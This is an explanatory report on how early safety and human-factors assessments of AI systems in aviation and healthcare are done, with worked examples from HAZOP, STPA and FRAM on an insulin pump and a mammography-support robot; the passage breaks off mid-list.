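# Early safety and human-factors assessment of AI systems: how it is done and what it can establish

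## What an early assessment of an AI system is

An early safety and human-factors assessment is a structured review of an AI system's design, done before the system enters use and often before it is built. The assessment team works out how the system and the people working with it could cause harm, then tells the designers what to change, what they must guarantee and what nobody can yet know. Safety engineers have long done this for aircraft and chemical plants. It is harder for AI because a machine-learning component's behaviour comes from data and training, so the team cannot look it up in a specification.

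### Hazard, risk and human factors

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm when circumstances are bad enough. For example, a burner left on in an empty kitchen is a hazard because it can start a fire if a tea towel hangs too close. The fire is the harm. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is, so the same hazard carries a lower risk in a kitchen with bare tiles than in one with curtains. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when working with technical systems, and the practice of designing systems to suit them. If a cooker has four burners in a square and four knobs in a row, and people keep turning the wrong knob, then finding out why they do it and which layout would stop them is a human-factors problem.

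At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings said that people define and measure risk, whereas safety depends on the level of risk they have agreed to accept. An assessment team can estimate a risk but cannot settle by analysis alone how much risk is tolerable, so it has to agree on its criteria with the people concerned before it starts.

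### What the team examines and what it hands over

The team assesses the sociotechnical system, meaning the AI together with its users, other equipment, procedures and organisation. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, argue that an AI component's effect on safety depends on the systems around it, what people do with it and the conditions at the time, so no component is safe or unsafe by itself.

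Two cases from the National Academies workshop show why an assessment should look at more than the model. Cummings pointed to Cruise, which expanded its self-driving cars into San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses, to show that a system that works in one place may not work in another. The psychologist Cristina Banks described a call centre that automated its easy calls, which had given staff a rest between hard ones. Staff stress and anxiety rose as a result, a harm that could occur even if the software made no mistakes.

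An early assessment needs safety engineers, human-factors specialists, data scientists, lawyers and people who do the job in question. Banks argued for bringing workers in early, while their needs can still shape the design. Stroeve and colleagues separate assessment from design, so that the assessors report problems and the design team decides how to fix them.

An early assessment produces a list of hazards, a set of requirements, a list of open questions and a recommendation to proceed or redesign. The requirements often begin as gaps in the design documents. For example, if the documents do not say how long a controller has to reject an AI suggestion, the team might assume ten seconds and assess the system on that basis. The design must then allow the controller ten seconds. In the method of Stroeve and colleagues, the team grades ten areas of performance, including safety, human factors,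 liability and environmental impact, as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. The designers move on to a more mature design if the grades are good enough and rework the current one if they are not.

### How early is early

Engineers describe a technology's maturity using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale developed by NASA. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society later added a matching scale of human readiness levels because many development programmes had neglected the people who would use the result. Human readiness is how fit the technology is for its intended users in the place where they will use it.

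| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Basic facts about human performance |
| 2 | A concept or application | Human-centred concepts and guidelines |
| 3 | Proof of concept for critical functions | Requirements for supporting the users |
| 4 | Components that work in the laboratory | Modelling, and tests of parts of the task |
| 5 | Components that work in a relevant environment | User evaluation of prototypes in simulations of parts of the task |
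| 6 | Prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | Demonstration of the full user design in a realistic simulation or the real setting |
| 7 | Prototype demonstration in operation | Tests in operation with representative users |
| 8 | A complete, qualified system | Tests and approval of the complete system with representative users |
| 9 | Success in real operations | Success in real operations, with monitoring of people and system together |

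"Early" here means levels 1 to 6, from first concept to prototype. At level 1 there is hardly a design to assess, so in practice assessment begins at level 2 or 3. Stroeve and colleagues place the integration of AI in air traffic control and the cockpit still at levels 1 to 6, including the runway sequencing assistant on which they try out their method.

The two scales should move together. A model may perform well in a demonstration (technology level 6) before anyone has worked out what its users need (human level 3). The project then looks more finished than it is, and an assessment that reports only the technology level will not show the gap.

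At the start, assessors also need to establish the level of automation, which is how much of the deciding and acting has passed from the person to the system. The table shows the six levels used by SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, alongside the categories used by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

| SESAR level | EASA level | Who decides and who acts |
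|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1A | The person takes every decision; the AI may help to carry it out |
| 1 | 1B | The AI supports the decision; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | 2A | The AI proposes a solution; the person approves it or chooses another; the AI carries it out under direction |
| 3 | 2B | The AI chooses and acts; the person supervises and overrides |
| 4 | 3A | The AI decides and acts within a fixed scope; the person steps in when the AI asks |
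| 5 | 3B | The AI decides and acts with no operator |

"Level 2" means different things in the two columns, so a report should say which scale it uses. At every level in the table, the AI gives full support for perceiving and analysing the situation. The levels differ in who chooses an action, who carries it out and who has final authority, so the assessors' questions differ too. At SESAR level 1, they ask whether the person will catch bad advice. At level 4, much depends on whether the AI detects that it has left its scope, and whether the person it then calls on is able to help.

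### Cheap to change, hard to know

Assessment starts this early because changes cost less then. Moving the cooker's knobs is easy while the design is still a drawing, but after a year of sales it requires a recall. Stroeve and colleagues warn that teams who leave safety, users and regulation until late risk expensive redesigns and missed hazards, and may even lose the whole project if they find they cannot meet a key requirement. However, a drawing contains little information. An assessor can see from it that the knobs do not match the burners, but has to guess how often people will leave the kitchen with a burner on and what they will have hung beside it.

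David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) contains the classic statement of this problem. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to tell what to change. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the first decade of the twentieth century, whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge advised preferring choices that remain easy to correct once mistakes come to light, rather than simply trying to forecast better.

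Collingridge was writing about whole technologies, and the dilemma is milder in one respect for a single product. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* refers to more than forty years of research on how people work with automated systems, and a team can apply that research to a design that exists only on paper. But the dilemma is probably worse for the AI component than for ordinary software. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, points out that a learned model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. Neither may exist at the concept stage, so an early assessment can often establish more about how people will work with the system than about how the model will behave.

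Repeating the assessment as the design matures reduces the problem but does not remove it. Stroeve and colleagues suggest looking broadly at how all the parts interact while readiness is low, and studying particular interactions, such as one user with one AI display, more closely when it is higher. A team may leave out a whole area of performance at first because the design has too little detail to judge it. The team lists certification objectives that do not yet apply so that the next round of assessment can cover them.

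### Certification, benchmarks and monitoring

Certification is an authority's legal recognition that a product, service, person or organisation meets set requirements. It takes place mainly at level 8, when there is a complete system to examine. A favourable early assessment does not give anyone legal permission to operate the system, but it helps prepare for certification. Stroeve and colleagues want the regulator's views at much lower levels, and the records of early studies can later form part of the case for approval.

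A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which developers score a model. If a model already exists, the score is useful to an assessor, but it does not measure how people use the model. If a model proposes a sound landing order 97 times in 100, for example, whether that is safe depends on what the controller does with the other three proposals, which further scoring cannot show. For safety-critical work, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society asks for trials in realistic conditions with representative users, who must show that they can detect the AI's failures and take over in time, even when their vigilance is low or other tasks distract them. An early assessment cannot supply that evidence, but planners can use it to decide which failures to include in the trial.

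Monitoring starts once the system is in service. EASA lists what authorities should then ask about, including falling performance, misuse, unexpected behaviour and data drift, where live data become less like the data used to build the model. Before service begins, a team can plan how to detect these problems and who will respond, but it has no observations of them yet.

### The rules that prompt the work

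In the European Union, the main legal pressure for early assessment comes from the AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include the safety components of transport infrastructure and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Article 9 requires providers of such systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The Act does not prescribe a review at the concept stage, but a provider that first looks for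 risks when the design is finished will struggle to show that it reduced them by design.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products under the EU product-safety laws in section A of the Act's Annex I, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay leaves time for technical standards. A provider who follows them will have a presumption of conformity, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

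The directly applicable high-risk rules no longer cover machinery. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into machinery law. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing on behalf of workers in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that standards cannot replace the missing law in the meantime. Their example is a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The hazard is the same whichever regulation covers it, so a design team has the same reason to look for it now.

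Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, and EASA is drafting those rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, that public comments closed in March 2026, and that EASA had yet to respond in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular branches of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of its Concept Paper on AI for comment. The paper is guidance, not law, and the draft (EASA, 2026) extends it to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI, and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

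A team designing an aviation system at the end of 2026 is working towards requirements that are still in draft. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical talks between authorities and applicants to avoid late surprises. It suggests that, before discussing approval in detail, authorities ask applicants to describe the system's intended function, its operational limits, the human role, the data sources, the validation evidence and the plan for monitoring. It adds that applicants have to show that the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations, because simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

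## Describing a system that has not been built

An assessment team needs much the same description that EASA suggests authorities request from applicants, because its members must agree on what the system is before they can look for hazards in it. They write this description in a concept of operations, a document covering who will use the system, for what purpose, where and under which conditions.

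### Writing the concept of operations

A British project called SAM produced a short example for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) adapted the car industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation. They placed today's smart pumps at level 2 because these can check the drug and the patient automatically. They then wrote a scenario for a future level 5 pump that gives insulin to a 68-year-old with diabetes and sepsis. The table compares their scenario with the seven things a team has to settle.

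| What to settle | What the scenario contains |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Controlling the patient's blood sugar with insulin |
| Boundary | The pump and a blood-sampling device; no other infusions |
| Users | A nurse, whose identity the pump checks by barcode |
| Other equipment | Barcodes on the syringe and prescription; the sampling device, which measures blood sugar continuously |
| Division of roles | The pump programmes itself, starts without a person's final confirmation, and learns how much insulin the patient needs |
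| Conditions of use | Intensive care, within programmed limits on the infusion rate |
| If the AI is unavailable | Nothing yet |

Assessors can easily draw the system's boundary too tightly. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, begin by asking which outside elements interact with the system and how they influence it. When the Royal Free Hospital in London replaced 460 intensive-care pumps, the new pumps needed a software upgrade that affected every medical device linked to the electronic patient record (Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, *Pumped to be world first*, 2025). An assessment of the pumps alone would have missed those devices.

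A description that says only "a clinician supervises" leaves the division of roles too vague to assess. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that separates the people doing the task from the people overseeing it. In their example, an AI tool marks possible bleeding on head scans and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance. The template also includes the time the organisation allows for this work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that a poorly designed arrangement can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it.

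In the last row of the table, the team has to write down how the nurse finds out that the AI has stopped, what the nurse does next, and whether the ward still has enough staff with the skill to do it. Writing "revert to manual" is not enough. The team should treat partial failures separately, because the failure may be harder to notice when a pump has lost its blood-sugar readings but is still running than when it has switched off.

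### Breaking the work into tasks

A concept of operations describes the system as a whole. To find out what people will have to do, the team uses task analysis, a family of methods for breaking work into steps.

Hierarchical task analysis starts from a goal, such as "give the insulin", and divides it into smaller goals and then into actions, with a plan for their order. It is usually the best place to start because it gives the team a complete list of tasks to check with users. Sujan and colleagues worked with an anaesthetist, a nurse and a pharmacist to map the existing infusion process this way, and then mapped the process as it would be with the autonomous pump. A hierarchy does not show how long tasks take or which ones compete for attention.

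A tabular task analysis takes the steps from the hierarchy and adds columns for the information each step requires, where the user finds it, what feedback follows and what could go wrong. The work is slow, so teams tend to keep it for steps where a mistake could cause serious harm. It is good at exposing missing information. For example, it can show that a nurse must judge whether the insulin rate is sensible when the screen shows only the current rate.

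If the concern is time, a timeline is more useful, because it plots the tasks against a clock and shows whether a person has to do two things at once. A sequence diagram has a column for each person and machine, with arrows for the messages between them, and suits handovers. In a link analysis, the team draws a plan of the room or screen and adds a line each time someone looks, reaches or walks from one place to another. Many long lines between two things suggest that they should be closer together. The team can count these looks and movements on an existing ward, but for a future one it has to estimate them or build a mock-up.

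### A timeline with three versions of events

For an AI system, a timeline works better with separate columns for what is actually happening, what the AI computes and what the user believes. In this invented example, a level 5 insulin pump is treating a patient who also receives glucose from a separate drip. A nurse disconnects the drip to take the patient for a scan. Blood sugar is given in millimoles per litre, and anything below 4 is too low.

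| Time | Real state | What the AI computes | What the nurse believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Steady at 9.0 | Reads 9.0; keeps insulin at 4 units an hour | The pump has the sugar under control |
| 02:10 | 9.0; the nurse disconnects the glucose | Has no data on the drip; forecasts 9.0 and keeps the rate | The pump will cut the insulin to allow for the missing glucose |
| 02:40 | 7.4 and falling | Reads 7.4; cuts insulin to 3 units; forecasts 7.0 | No alarm, so the sugar is steady |
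| 03:10 | 5.2 and falling | Reads 5.2; cuts insulin to 1 unit; forecasts 5.0 | No alarm, so the sugar is steady |
| 03:40 | 3.6 and falling | Reads 3.6; stops the insulin and sounds the alarm | The sugar has dropped suddenly, so the pump may be faulty |

The sensor is accurate throughout, and the software works as its designers intended. But from 02:10 the nurse is wrong about what the pump will do, and nothing corrects the mistake for ninety minutes. The last column lets the team see that the nurse was misled because the pump gave no warning. Without that column, they would see only a poor forecast and might ask for a better model. The designers could connect the pump to the drip, or have it raise an alert when blood sugar keeps falling below its forecast. Sujan and colleagues similarly ask whether their own pump should alert staff only after it has failed to control the blood sugar, or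 earlier, so that they can prepare to take over.

The team made up the times and values, so the timeline shows that this chain of events is possible but not how often it would happen. The timeline also depends on a guess about how nurses will behave once they have such a pump.

### The envisioned-world problem

That guess is hard to improve by watching nurses today. A new tool changes the work, including what counts as expertise and how things go wrong, so findings about present practice may not apply once the tool arrives. Woods and Dekker (2000) called this the envisioned-world problem in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*. *Addressing the envisioned world problem* (Miller and Feigh, 2019) lists the four difficulties they identified. People imagine several different versions of the future system, and each version is vague about much of the work. Their ideas can lose touch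 with the research on how such changes turn out. Advocates are too confident that the system will have exactly the effects they predict.

Software engineers' work is changing now. In *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026) warn that engineers may be using AI tools to solve problems they will no longer have. They describe a future in which AI produces software directly from requests and engineers maintain the systems that do this. Of the four practitioners they interviewed, two said that parts of the industry were already moving this way, while one doubted that engineers' unwritten knowledge could ever be fully captured. An assessor who studied only how programmers write code today could therefore prepare for a job that engineers will no longer do.

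Researchers can study future work by giving experienced people a problem from it. Dekker and Woods did this in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) for a planned system, not yet built, in which pilots would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would step in only for exceptions. They wrote mock handbook pages and drew radar pictures for the future system, and brought in four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. They then presented an incident in which an aircraft lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, near a stream of rush-hour traffic.

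One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft at once, but another said that would be "a mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controllers with messages. If they took over only the leading aircraft, they could not tell what the ones behind would do. In the end, one asked whether they had to do anything at all. Dekker and Woods concluded that the role itself trapped controllers, because stepping in early meant acting on little evidence and waiting for more could leave no time to help.

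The researchers used still pictures and set no time limit, so the session cannot show how often controllers would fail. It does show that "manage the exceptions", a simple-looking line in a concept of operations, can describe a very difficult job. Other incidents in the same series of studies, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, led to the same dilemma. Dekker and Woods argue that training could not remove the dilemma. This seems plausible because the conflict is between evidence and time, but they did not test it. A design team could run a similar session with paper and a few experienced users before writing any software.

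Another approach is to start with what the new tool will not change. Miller and Feigh, who work on spaceflight, recommend identifying such constraints and imagining the future work before choosing the technology. For example, a message between Earth and Mars takes at least four minutes each way, whatever equipment the astronauts carry. In *Envisaging the Future Air Traffic Management System*, Neal, Flach and colleagues (2011) similarly worked from the system's purposes and functions to people's roles and the tools they would need. As a warning against starting with technology, Miller and Feigh cite an automated air traffic control project that cost $5 billion over 14 years and never entered service. They blame its failure on a poor definition of the future work, although a project of that size could have failed for several reasons.

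### Work as imagined and work as done

Even a description of today's work can be wrong. Human-factors specialists distinguish work as imagined, which is how managers and designers think people do a job and how procedures describe it, from work as done, which is how people actually do it. The difference is often a sensible response to conflicting demands rather than carelessness.

The SAM project looked for this difference in intensive care. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes how the project used four scenarios at different levels of automation to explore people's views on risk, handover and accident investigation. To examine safety, the researchers combined three methods, including the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM). In FRAM, analysts divide the work into functions, which are things that people or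 machines do. For each function, they record what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what controls it and how much time it has. They then trace how variation in one function affects others, because small variations can combine into a large effect even when every function is working normally.

Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, applied the method to a 20-bed unit in the English Midlands that used smart pumps and paper prescriptions. Their model has 38 functions. The official process runs from a written prescription through preparation and a second nurse's check to the infusion, but in practice:

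- Nurses sometimes gave a drug on a doctor's spoken order, or before any order, and obtained the prescription afterwards.
- The second check could be thorough, brief or missing, and sometimes came after the infusion had started. A nurse asked to check a colleague's infusion might have to leave a patient to do it.
- Nurses sometimes used a vein access site in poor condition because delaying an urgent drug would have been worse.

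Some patients had 10 to 20 infusions at once, and certain drugs could not share an access point, so nurses had to keep deciding which drug could wait. They also disconnected all but the most critical infusions when a patient went for a scan. The invented timeline goes wrong at this kind of moment.

The findings bear on the design of an autonomous pump. Furniss and colleagues warn that a system which blocks every infusion without a written prescription "could be disastrous in urgent cases". Sujan and colleagues suggest requiring an electronic order but letting a nurse override it, with reminders to the doctor to complete the order later. The problem is likely to grow with the level of automation, because a nurse who programmes a pump can adjust to an unusual situation, but a level 5 pump programmes itself, so its designers must provide for the adjustment in advance.

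The FRAM study covers only one unit, and the researchers left the effects of new technology to future work. They relied mainly on workshops with clinicians from the project team, supported by two walks through the process, so the model partly reflects what staff said they did. Observing night shifts might have revealed more. A description also stops being correct once the system is in use. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, a 2026 paper, notes that people adapt a tool in ways its designers did not intend.

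### Keeping a register of assumptions

Since parts of the description will be guesses, the team should keep them in a register of assumptions. Each entry is a single statement that could turn out to be false, such as "a nurse can always hear the alarm". "Staff will use the pump properly" is too loose to check. For the insulin pump, three entries might look like this:

| Assumption | Basis | What depends on it | Who checks, and how | Status |
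|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pump receives data on every infusion that affects blood sugar | None | The pump's forecasts | The designer confirms the data links | Open |
| 2. A nurse can always hear the alarm | The unit usually has one nurse per patient | The alarm as a safeguard | The ward manager observes nights, breaks and scans | Open |
| 3. A prescription exists before the infusion starts | Hospital procedure | A lock that stops the pump from starting without one | A nurse compares the procedure with practice | False; change the lock |

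The team adds an entry whenever someone fills a gap in the design documents with a guess, and it later turns some entries into requirements for the designers. It should first check the assumptions that have little evidence but support many conclusions. The third column matters most when an assumption fails, because the team can use it to find which conclusions to reopen. If the third assumption failed, a finding that two syringe labels look alike would still hold, but any finding that relies on the lock would not.

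If nobody had checked that third assumption, the team would have counted the lock as a safeguard against giving the wrong drug. Methods such as HAZOP, a group review that applies prompt words to each step of a process, and STPA, which looks for control actions that become unsafe in some context, start from the description. The description does not include urgent infusions given on a spoken order, so the analysts could easily miss the danger of blocking one. They might even ask the designers to make the lock harder to bypass. A user trial planned from the same description would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because every simulated patient would arrive with a prescription.

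## Finding hazards from a design on paper

To find hazards, safety engineers use methods that take them through the whole design description in a fixed order, because people in an open discussion tend to raise the dangers they were already worried about. HAZOP and STPA both work on a design that exists only on paper. Failure modes and effects analysis, an older method, becomes more useful once the team knows which parts the system will contain.

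### HAZOP: how could each step go wrong?

Engineers created the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for chemical plants. They apply prompt words, called guidewords, to each part of the process. For example, they might apply "reverse" to the flow in a pipe and ask what would happen if the product ran backwards. In an AI system, the parts are usually steps from the task analysis. Typical guidewords are "not done", "more", "less", "early", "late" and "other than".

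The group needs a trained leader who did not design the system, someone to keep the record, the designers, and people who do the job. They work as follows:

1. The leader picks a step, and the group agrees on what should happen there.
2. The group combines the step with a guideword to describe a deviation from that intention.
3. If the deviation could really happen, they list its possible causes and follow its consequences.
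4. They note the safeguards already in the design. If these are too weak, they write down an action and who will take it.
5. They repeat this for the other guidewords, then move to the next step.

The invented extract below uses the autonomous insulin pump from the earlier timeline. It covers the step "the pump lowers the insulin rate as blood sugar falls", and the consequence in every row is that the patient's blood sugar drops too low.

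| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Safeguard in the design | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not done | The pump keeps the old rate | The sampling device has stopped sending readings | None described | Define a safe rate for when readings stop, and sound an alarm |
| Late | The pump lowers the rate after blood sugar has already fallen far | The software has no data on the glucose drip | Alarm at low blood sugar | Connect the pump to the drip |
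| Less | The pump lowers the rate too little | The patient has become more sensitive to insulin | Limits on the infusion rate | Ask clinicians whether the limits are tight enough |
| Other than | The pump responds to another patient's readings | Someone has paired it with the wrong sampling device | None; the barcodes cover only the nurse, syringe and prescription | Add the sampling device to the barcode check |

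The second row leads to a fix the timeline had already suggested. The fourth is new, and a team could easily miss it without an unusual prompt like "other than". A full form also has columns for severity and remarks, and a number for each row so that people can trace a requirement back to its reason.

The number of rows grows quickly because the group applies every guideword to every part of the process. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applied guidewords to diagrams of people working with robots. One robot was a motorised walker that helps frail patients stand up. That task has nine conditions, such as "the robot is in front of the patient", and applying six guidewords to each gives 54 deviations. Across the walker's tasks and the messages between patient and robot, the analyst considered 993 deviations. Of these, 297 made sense and 157 led to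 a recommendation. Many pointed to the same hazard, so the final list had only 16.

The analysis took less than half a month of one person's time, because the analyst worked mostly alone from diagrams that experts had checked. The list included every hazard that an earlier workshop had found and some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Guiochet's own laboratory trained the analysts, so another team might take longer or find fewer hazards.

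A HAZOP group looks at one deviation at a time and can miss harm that occurs only when two or three deviations combine. It can also miss a hazard that no guideword suggests. Guiochet's diagrams, for example, did not show the surroundings, so nothing prompted the analyst to ask whether a deviation would be worse in poor light.

Some teams change the guidewords or apply them to something different. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) looked for ethical hazards by comparing what a home robot does with what its user expects. The robot offers to set up a video call when it detects that someone may be lonely. The guideword "more" led the researchers to a case in which the robot wrongly detects loneliness and the person starts to doubt their own feelings. The only participants were the five researchers, so the trial shows that the prompts can produce such ideas but not how well they would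 work with real users.

### STPA: which commands could become unsafe?

In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it. An automatic protection system had closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) points out that the safety devices did what their designers intended. Leveson argues that software causes most of its accidents this way, because it does not wear out like a valve but can carry out its instructions exactly in a situation where they are unsafe.

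Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. Analysts treat safety as a control problem and ask which commands could be unsafe, and when. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the main manual and describes the method in four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The team agrees on the losses it wants to prevent, such as a patient's death, then on the hazards that could lead to them. For the insulin pump, one hazard is that the insulin rate does not suit the amount of glucose the patient is receiving. The team restates this hazard as a constraint, a rule the system must follow: the insulin rate must always suit the glucose supply. Dobbe notes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that defining hazards as states the system should never be in gives designers more freedom to design them out.

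**The control structure.** Next, the team draws a diagram of who or what controls what. Downward arrows show commands, and upward arrows show feedback. The pump sets the insulin rate and receives blood-sugar readings. The nurse starts and stops the pump, hears its alarms, and connects and disconnects the glucose drip. The diagram shows that the pump and the nurse both affect the patient's blood sugar, but the pump receives no information about what the nurse has done to the drip.

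To find **unsafe control actions**, the team asks of each command whether a hazard could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.

| | The pump lowers the insulin rate | The nurse disconnects the glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pump keeps the rate after the glucose has stopped | The nurse leaves the glucose running after the insulin has stopped |
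| Given in the wrong situation | The pump lowers the rate when blood sugar is high | The nurse disconnects it when blood sugar is already low |
| Wrong time or order | The pump lowers the rate after blood sugar has fallen too far | The nurse disconnects it before anyone has lowered the insulin |
| Wrong duration | The pump keeps the rate low after the glucose has resumed | The nurse leaves it off after the insulin is back at its full rate |

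**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team works out why a controller would do each of these things. Every controller has a process model, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. In a person this is a mental model, and in software it may be a few stored values. Many scenarios begin when the process model is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that vibrated as it unfolded its legs. The computer received a signal that the craft had touched down, so it switched off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air.

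For the pump, one scenario is the nurse's mistaken belief from the timeline. The team can turn this into a requirement, for example that the screen must show whether the pump is receiving data from the drip. Scenarios also cover ordinary breakdowns, such as a motor that keeps running after the software sends a command to slow down. Beginners often get stuck building scenarios, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure that makes gaps easier for reviewers to see.

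### Choosing and combining the methods

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the system's parts, asks how each could fail, and traces the effects up to the whole system. The method was developed for physical equipment, where parts crack, jam and wear out. It still suits the pump's motor, battery and tubing, but it suits the AI less well because a model that gives bad advice usually has no broken part to list, and designers would learn very little from an entry like "AI fails".

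| | FMEA | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team needs | A list of parts and the ways each can fail | A list of steps or flows, with the intention behind each | A list of losses and a drawing of commands and feedback |
| What it finds easily | The effects of one broken part | Steps that people or machines miss, mistime or get wrong | Controllers that conflict or have a wrong picture of the situation |
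| What it tends to overlook | Harm with nothing broken | Combinations of deviations, and hazards that no guideword suggests | Anything missing from the drawing, and slow changes in everyday practice |

There are few good comparisons of HAZOP and STPA. Leveson describes one that other researchers carried out on a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team had studied the system before it started up and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later occurred, partly because the team had not identified that a gas supply valve needed to close when another unit shut down. An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire. Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve, and the researchers said the main difference was in what the HAZOP team had not considered adequately.

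This is only one plant, and Leveson has an obvious interest in the newer method. However, the case shows that a long list of actions from experts may still be incomplete. STPA results also depend on the people involved. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, expect that different analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents and so find different hazards.

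STPA can take a lot of expert time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. That is far more work than Guiochet's half-month, although the systems were very different. The engineers found defects, and doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

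If a team has time for only one method, HAZOP is a good choice when the work follows a clear sequence of steps. STPA is better when a person supervises the AI, or when several people and machines act on the same thing. A team designing an AI system for safety-critical work will often face both situations and should combine the methods, starting with a small control drawing to see where conflicts are likely. FMEA can follow once the designers have chosen the hardware. Carlucci and colleagues added FRAM to look for slow changes in practice. The infusion researchers used the same method to trace small variations in nurses' work.

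### A robot that supports patients during a mammogram

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combines two methods to assess an early design of MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that support patients during breast X-rays. Patients must hold awkward positions for these X-rays, which some wheelchair users and others with little upper-body strength cannot do. Staff cannot hold them in place because of the radiation. MammoBot uses thermal cameras to estimate the patient's posture and force sensors to limit how hard it pushes. A radiographer (the specialist who takes the X-rays) supervises it.

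The team first mapped the procedure with radiographers, roboticists and a charity for people with spinal injuries, and wrote 19 requirements. They then applied SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer-based systems. It has five guidewords:

- **Omission:** the robot does not do something it should.
- **Commission:** it does something without a valid reason.
- **Early:** it acts too soon.
- **Late:** it acts too late.
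- **Value:** it uses or produces a wrong value, such as too much force.

The group included radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and lawyers. They recorded 77 deviations at 18 actions and decisions in the procedure, and rated 33 of them as high hazards. Some examples are:

| Guideword | Deviation | Hazard level | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot does not recognise a request to stop | High | Provide several ways to stop it, at least one independent of the screen |
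| Commission | The X-ray fires by accident | High | Require confirmation and a separate hardware switch |
| Early | The arms move before all checks are complete | High | Keep the motors off until the patient is ready, the posture is valid and the radiographer agrees |
| Late | The system takes too long to start | Annoyance | Start it before the patient enters the room |
| Value | The robot uses wrong posture measurements | High | Calibrate regularly and use a more robust posture model |

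Acting early was usually more dangerous than acting late. The group rated 7 of the 12 "early" deviations as high, compared with 2 of the 14 "late" ones. Ten of the late ones were just annoyances. The two rated high were delays in detecting a fault and in obeying a request to stop. Either delay leaves the robot moving when it should be still.

Stefanakos and colleagues then used STPA to look at what the radiographer and patient might do, since they had already covered technical faults. They found 35 unsafe control actions. For example, a radiographer might accept the posture reading before the patient has settled, or a patient might move away before the arms have returned to a safe position. They also listed seven errors that could happen at any stage:

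- missing a step;
- receiving unclear feedback;
- misreading the system's status;
- acting too early or too late;
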